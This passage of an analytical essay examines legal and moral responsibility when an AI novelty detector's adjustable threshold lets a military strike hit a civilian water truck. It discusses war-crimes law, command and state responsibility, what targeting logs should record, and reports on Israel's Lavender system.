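A flag might not have saved the driver either. At a threshold of 1.0, the detector raises about 1,655 flags per 10,000 inputs. If the crew could check only 300 of them, it would have had about a 14% chance of checking this truck by choosing at random, and about a 30% chance by starting with the highest scores. Someone would also have had to recognise it as a water truck.

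The 77% also doesn't measure fault. A careful commander could choose 1.0 and still miss a truck. At −0.15, the least-cost threshold for a ratio of 990, the detector would catch 90% of the novelties it misses at 1.0. If a higher percentage meant more blame, this commander would be more to blame than the careless one. A lower threshold is always available, so after any miss a prosecutor can find one that would probably have prevented it.

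A better test compares the chosen setting with the alternatives, using only what was known beforehand. With a cost ratio of 99, the expected penalty per 10,000 inputs is equivalent to about 6,870 nuisance alerts at 2.49 and 3,141 at 1.0, so choosing 2.49 more than doubled the expected penalty. A battery commander with a ratio of 5 who missed an unfamiliar aircraft at 2.49 would face the same 77%, even though 2.49 was the best setting for that mission.

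### Whether a recorded choice closes the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a machine learns its behaviour, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, so blaming them for it seems unfair. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could justly be held responsible for a war crime that the weapon committed.

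An adjustable threshold seems to close the gap in responsibility. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the classifier would mistake a water truck for a launcher, but somebody decided how unusual an object had to be before the crew got a warning, and a log can record who. This improves on the 2018 Iron Dome explanation, according to which the cause was "over-sensitivity", with no human or technical error. The argument relies on three premises of unequal strength.

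Someone must have chosen any fixed threshold, even a factory default that the company may have recorded only as a line of code. If the detector adjusts its own threshold in service, the setting could drift to a value nobody picked, such as 2.49. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary on weapons that keep learning after deployment, warns that certification may mean less once such a system meets conditions that were not present in testing.

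The person must also have known what the choice would do. A commander who raises a threshold cannot know that this truck will drive past, and can know the miss rate only roughly, but can be certain that a higher threshold won't catch more novelties. People ordinarily answer for risks they knowingly increase, such as by speeding through a village at night, even if they can't name the victim. But if the screen showed 69 misses in 100 and the true figure was 93, the commander accepted only the first number, and the testers who chose the stand-in novelties should explain the difference.

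Finally, the person must have been free to choose otherwise. This is the weakest premise, because someone else decides how many analysts to send, and a commander with only two may have no workable alternative to a high threshold.

Soldiers often accept responsibility on a much weaker basis than this. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

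Ramos did not need to have foreseen the error to take responsibility for it, in the sense of explaining the decision and accepting its consequences. If the threshold is recorded, the armed forces can identify an officer who can do the same. That officer does not necessarily deserve punishment, which was Sparrow's concern. The commander can justly be held responsible for running a greater risk than the mission required, but it remains as hard as before to hold anyone responsible for the classifier's wrong label.

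### When blame spreads, or lands on the nearest person

The Homeland Security News Wire commentary describes a hypothetical adaptive weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military target, and lists five candidates for the blame: the commander who authorised it, the operator who activated it, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. An adjustable threshold can add more candidates. If each specialist supplies one input, a commander could enter a cost ratio of 99 and still get a threshold of 2.50 because the intelligence staff had estimated that 1 input in 2,000 was novel instead of 1 in 100. Nobody in that unit chose 2.50, since the commander asked for caution and the intelligence officer may not have known that the estimate would be used to set a threshold.

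When several people contribute to a threshold, responsibility for its failure can still be traced if the software records each input separately. Investigators could then see, for example, that the prior was wrong and ask why. Responsibility is harder to assign when every input was reasonable but the combination was bad. In that case no individual is at fault, and the organisation has to answer for how it combined them.

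Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, describes the opposite danger, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

The operator in the third version of the story fits her description well. At a threshold of 1.0, a platform that scores 2,000 inputs an hour raises about 331 flags, 17 of them real. Checking them at a minute each takes five and a half hours for every hour of flight. If the drone had a crew of two, whoever staffed it made it very likely that somebody would raise the threshold or stop looking at the flags. An investigator who reads only the last log entry will find the operator's name and may not look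 further.

The commander in the second version had more control and is harder to see as a victim, though much depends on what the screen displayed. To judge the choice, the commander needed to see something like "misses about 69 in 100 unfamiliar objects, uncertain", not just "2.49" or "low". RUSI, a British defence institute, sets a stricter standard for targeting models that report their confidence. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, it says both analysts and commanders should know how such a model arrived at a target and at its confidence in that target. Few commanders could meet that standard for a novelty score, and they probably don't need to. They need to know which way to move the control to make the detector more sensitive, roughly how many novelties it will miss at the chosen setting, and how uncertain that estimate is.

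Blame also affects the threshold the next commander chooses. A missed truck leads to an inquiry, while nuisance alerts burden the crew without leading to one. A strike commander who doubles the cost ratio to avoid blame lowers the threshold from 1.0 to about 0.65, and nuisance alerts rise from 1,571 to about 2,540 per 10,000 inputs. In a battery that holds fire on every flag, the same caution could let missiles through. Inquiries would have to examine needless holds as well as wrong strikes to correct this bias.

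### Recklessness and war crimes

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sets out how the law might treat such cases. Some of the problems it describes with autonomous weapons are milder here because the drone's crew decides whether to fire. A court would need to establish both prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, and the two main treaties define these differently.

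| | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|
| Required result | Death or serious injury | None |
| Required state of mind | "Wilfully" | "Intentionally" |
| Is recklessness enough? | Yes, according to the ICRC's commentary and international tribunals, though some scholars disagree | No, according to many scholars |
| Is negligence enough? | No | No |

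Recklessness means foreseeing that one's conduct may bring about a forbidden result and deliberately taking an unjustifiable risk of it. A commander who accepts a 69% miss rate foresees that some unfamiliar objects will go unflagged, but so does one who accepts 16%. Nearly every detector misses something, so if accepting a known miss rate were enough, almost any use of a novelty detector would be reckless. Whether a commander was reckless therefore depends mainly on whether the risk was justifiable.

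The risk should also be measured by the chance that an unflagged contact is unfamiliar, not by the miss rate. If 1 input in 100 is novel, that chance is about 0.7% at a threshold of 2.49 and 0.2% at 1.0. It can be much higher among contacts that the classifier calls launchers, because real launchers are rare. If 1 in 5 of those contacts is novel, the chance is about 15% at 2.49 and 4.5% at 1.0. A commander who knew this, had time to check and raised the threshold only to get a quieter watch would have a hard time justifying the risk. A commander facing an imminent launch might be able to justify it.

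A prosecutor could instead argue that the person was practically certain an attack would hit civilians, which both treaties cover even if the person didn't want that result. Suppose one missed novelty in 1,000 ends in a wrongful strike. Over 500 hours at a threshold of 2.49, the detector misses about 6,900 novelties, and at least one wrongful strike is almost certain. But the same argument would count against a threshold of 1.0, where the chance over the same period is still about 80%. The argument is also about a campaign, while the legal test is what the person knew about a particular attack.

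*Dolus eventualis* is a state of mind between recklessness and certainty, in which a person foresees a likely harm and accepts it. Scholars disagree about whether the Rome Statute covers it. According to a summary of an article by Bo from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, including it would extend the Statute to people who knowingly accept that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. Most cases where humans and machines work together, though, would not meet even this lower requirement. The commander in the truck case probably would not meet it either, since being generally aware that detectors miss things falls far short of accepting that a particular strike is likely to kill civilians.

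That leaves negligence, which some states punish. Bo and colleagues mention national laws that criminalise some negligent war crimes, and US laws on negligent death that could apply to some wartime conduct. Other states would treat a carelessly set threshold as a disciplinary matter.

Certification can serve as evidence when a threshold fails. Bo and colleagues write that users may assume a weapon's developers and testers acted in good faith, and that departing from the uses authorised in its legal review can help to prove intent or knowledge. A commander who chose 2.49, within the certified range, could rely on that assumption, but an operator's decision to override a limit at 1.5 could count as evidence of intent or knowledge. When a certified range covers several missions, though, not every setting in it is reasonable for each one. The commander's position would be much weaker if the manual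 recommended 2.49 only for air defence and the commander used it for another mission.

#### The operator who did not stop the strike

Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers an operator who fails to stop a weapon programmed to attack tanks from targeting a bus full of civilians. War-crime provisions mostly describe actions, such as launching an attack, so it is unclear whether they cover a failure to suspend one. Most national legal systems treat an omission as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to act. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute has no equivalent clause, and its drafters deleted a provision on omissions.

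Bo argues that the duty to suspend an unlawful attack can apply to those who carry it out, including operators. The person must also have been able to act. The Asser Institute, describing later work by Bo, notes that this kind of liability depends on the operator having had control. An operator who saw a hose and a water tank on the camera had reason to intervene, whatever the detector indicated, but one who got no flag and saw nothing odd did not.

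Raising the threshold half an hour earlier was an action, so the problem of omissions does not arise. But it weakened a precaution, and neither treaty makes a failure to take precautions a war crime in itself. A court might still use the adjustment as evidence of what the operator intended.

Both works also point to a gap in the treaties on indiscriminate attacks. The treaties do not define a separate crime for attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from military targets, so international judges have treated them as attacks directed against civilians. That crime fits someone who meant to hit civilians better than someone who risked hitting them. A conviction is even less likely in the truck case, because the crew aimed at a particular object it believed was a launcher.

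#### Commanders answering for others

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish war crimes by their subordinates. Its mental requirement is lower, because the Rome Statute requires only that a military commander should have known. If the logs had shown for weeks that operators were raising the threshold without permission, a commander could hardly claim ignorance.

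Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and raising a threshold isn't one. If the operator had no guilty state of mind when the weapon hit the truck, there was no war crime for the commander to prevent. Some scholars suggest treating the weapon as the subordinate. Others reply that an offence requires intent or knowledge, which a machine cannot have. The states that discuss autonomous weapons at the UN have also agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines.

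Commanders must also have had effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias, whom Bo and colleagues cite, would say a commander has effective control when they monitor the weapon in real time and can adjust its instructions or abort the mission. They also think a commander could be negligent for not installing an available update that would make the weapon more accurate. An adjustable threshold gives a commander more control, so on this view it strengthens the case against a commander who misuses it. Some commanders may prefer a fixed threshold for that reason.

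#### Developers

The developer who fixed 2.49 at the factory is the least likely of the three to face a criminal court. Bo and colleagues consider aiding and abetting the most suitable basis for liability, but it requires that someone committed a crime and that the developer knew the work would assist it. The Rome Statute further requires that the help was given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A threshold written in peacetime may also be too far removed from the armed conflict for the law of war crimes to apply, although an update during the war might not be. Identifying the developer is also difficult because many teams contribute to the software, and a commander who later adjusts its settings blurs the line between developer and user.

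How much the developer is to blame depends largely on what it disclosed. If the developer explained in the manual that the 2.49 threshold was meant for air defence and would miss most unfamiliar objects, the people who put the detector on a strike drone took over the risk. Sparrow made a similar point about programmers who are open about a weapon's limitations. If the developer knew and didn't mention it, it deserves most of the blame, even if no war-crimes court could convict anyone who works there.

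### State responsibility

A state is responsible for breaches of international law by its agents, including breaches that are not war crimes. For a missed novelty, holding the state responsible is usually more promising than prosecuting an individual, because it does not require proving that one person was guilty. A state also remains responsible when members of its armed forces exceed their authority, as Schmitt reminds Israel in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The state would therefore still be responsible if an operator set the threshold to 2.49 against orders.

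The claimant still has to show a breach, and an accident is not automatically one. The ICRC's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (2023) notes a debate about whether a violation of the rule on distinguishing civilians has to be deliberate before the state is responsible. If it does, the truck incident may not qualify. The claimant could also argue that the state failed in its duty to take feasible precautions, which includes verifying targets. A state that gave a strike unit an air-defence setting, or assigned two people to check 331 flags an hour, would have to explain why it could not do better.

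The driver's family might receive money without any finding of guilt. Some armed forces assess the results of every strike. Bo and colleagues list compensation and *ex gratia* payments, which are made without admitting liability, among the possible outcomes.

The type of investigation can also affect whether anyone examines the threshold. In the United States, technical mishaps usually trigger safety investigations, but a detector that misses a truck scoring 1.8 at a threshold of 2.49 has worked as set, so people may not see the miss as a malfunction. Administrative investigations have a broader scope and can identify systemic problems as well as individual misconduct. Critics cited by Bo and colleagues complain that internal inquiries treat each incident as a separate event. A single missed truck looks like bad luck, so an inquiry into it could overlook that ten units had raised their thresholds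 in the same month, which would point to a shortage of analysts.

### What the log has to contain

Bo and colleagues expect digital logs to help investigators trace conduct to particular people, though they say the practical effects are not well understood. Six kinds of log entry about a threshold would settle most of the questions above.

| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Threshold in force, with the time of every change | Was the detector at 2.49 when it scored the truck? |
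| Score of each input, with the software version | Would a threshold of 1.0 have produced a flag? |
| Name and authority of whoever made each change | Was the operator allowed to raise it? |
| Reason, written at the time | Did the change serve the mission or only reduce the workload? |
| Error curve and assumptions on the screen | What could that person have foreseen? |
| Unchecked flags and number of people checking them | Could the crew have coped with a lower setting? |

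Units that keep any log will probably record the first and third, since software does this easily. The fifth is easy to forget. If the developers later correct the curve, investigators will see 93% where the commander saw 69%, and the choice will look worse than it was. The software should therefore store a copy of what it displayed. The version number also matters because updates can change the scores.

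The software has to store the score for every input, including those the detector did not flag. Scores take almost no space, even at 2,000 an hour. Images take far more, so the software could keep them only for objects that the crew fired at and for a random sample of the others.

Reasons for a change are harder to collect. A crew in a hurry will click the first item on any menu, and will soon default to typing "operational" in a free-text box. Automatically recording one short spoken sentence when someone moves the control would probably produce better evidence. For large changes, the system could also prompt a second officer to confirm.

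Even a complete log is useful only to people who have access to it. Bo and colleagues point out that outside investigators generally depend on a state's willingness to share information, unless the UN Security Council gives them binding authority. Storing a copy with an office outside the unit's chain of command would at least keep the people under investigation from controlling the only record.

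### The reports about Lavender

The best-known account of a wartime threshold being moved concerns Israel's Lavender system, which, unlike the system in the truck case, is not a novelty detector. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, reports that the system rates nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, based on their likeness to known militants. Lowering that threshold marks more people as possible targets, while lowering a novelty detector's threshold does nearly the opposite, because it raises doubt about more objects.

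The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found 90% correctly linked to Hamas. One senior officer, called B., described constant pressure for more targets. On days without enough highly rated people, B. recalled, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. A broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

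If this is accurate, the 90% had little bearing on the lower settings. A sample taken at one threshold measures accuracy for the people rated above it, and a lower threshold adds people with lower ratings. Suppose a threshold marks 10,000 people, 90% of them correctly, and a lower one adds 5,000, of whom 60% are correct. Overall accuracy falls only to 80%, but the number wrongly marked triples, from 1,000 to 3,000. The sample also checked for links to Hamas, and a link does not make someone a lawful target.

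B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and described the human contribution as just a stamp of approval. This is close to Elish's crumple zone, since the approving officer's name would be on a decision largely determined by the rating. But B. was also a senior officer defending the method, who trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. The people who demanded more targets and those who authorised the lower threshold had more influence over the result. The account does not identify them or give the values or dates of the changes.

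The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects the account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence. Its regulations require a human analyst to identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it and an operational commander to decide on the strike. The military says a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack.

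B. is the only source for the claim that the threshold was lowered on slow days, but other evidence supports the existence of a threshold. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said of a similar system, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) also writes that officers reportedly set Lavender's threshold, but it relies partly on media reports and could not document when or where the army used the tools.

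Schmitt defends the system in the Lieber Institute article but acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses it. He thinks the criticism of 20-second checks ignores the other steps in the targeting process. He is also especially troubled by reports that analysts accepted the output without further assessment.

The two accounts differ mainly on what happened after a person received a high rating. If analysts investigated each person independently, as the IDF maintains, a lower threshold gave them more files to read and increased the risk of error only indirectly. If they checked little beyond the person's sex, the threshold nearly determined whom the army would bomb. Human Rights Watch complains that tools of this kind lack the documentation needed to apportion responsibility. A record of each day's threshold, who approved it and how long analysts spent on each file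 would largely settle the matter, but the IDF does not appear to have published one.
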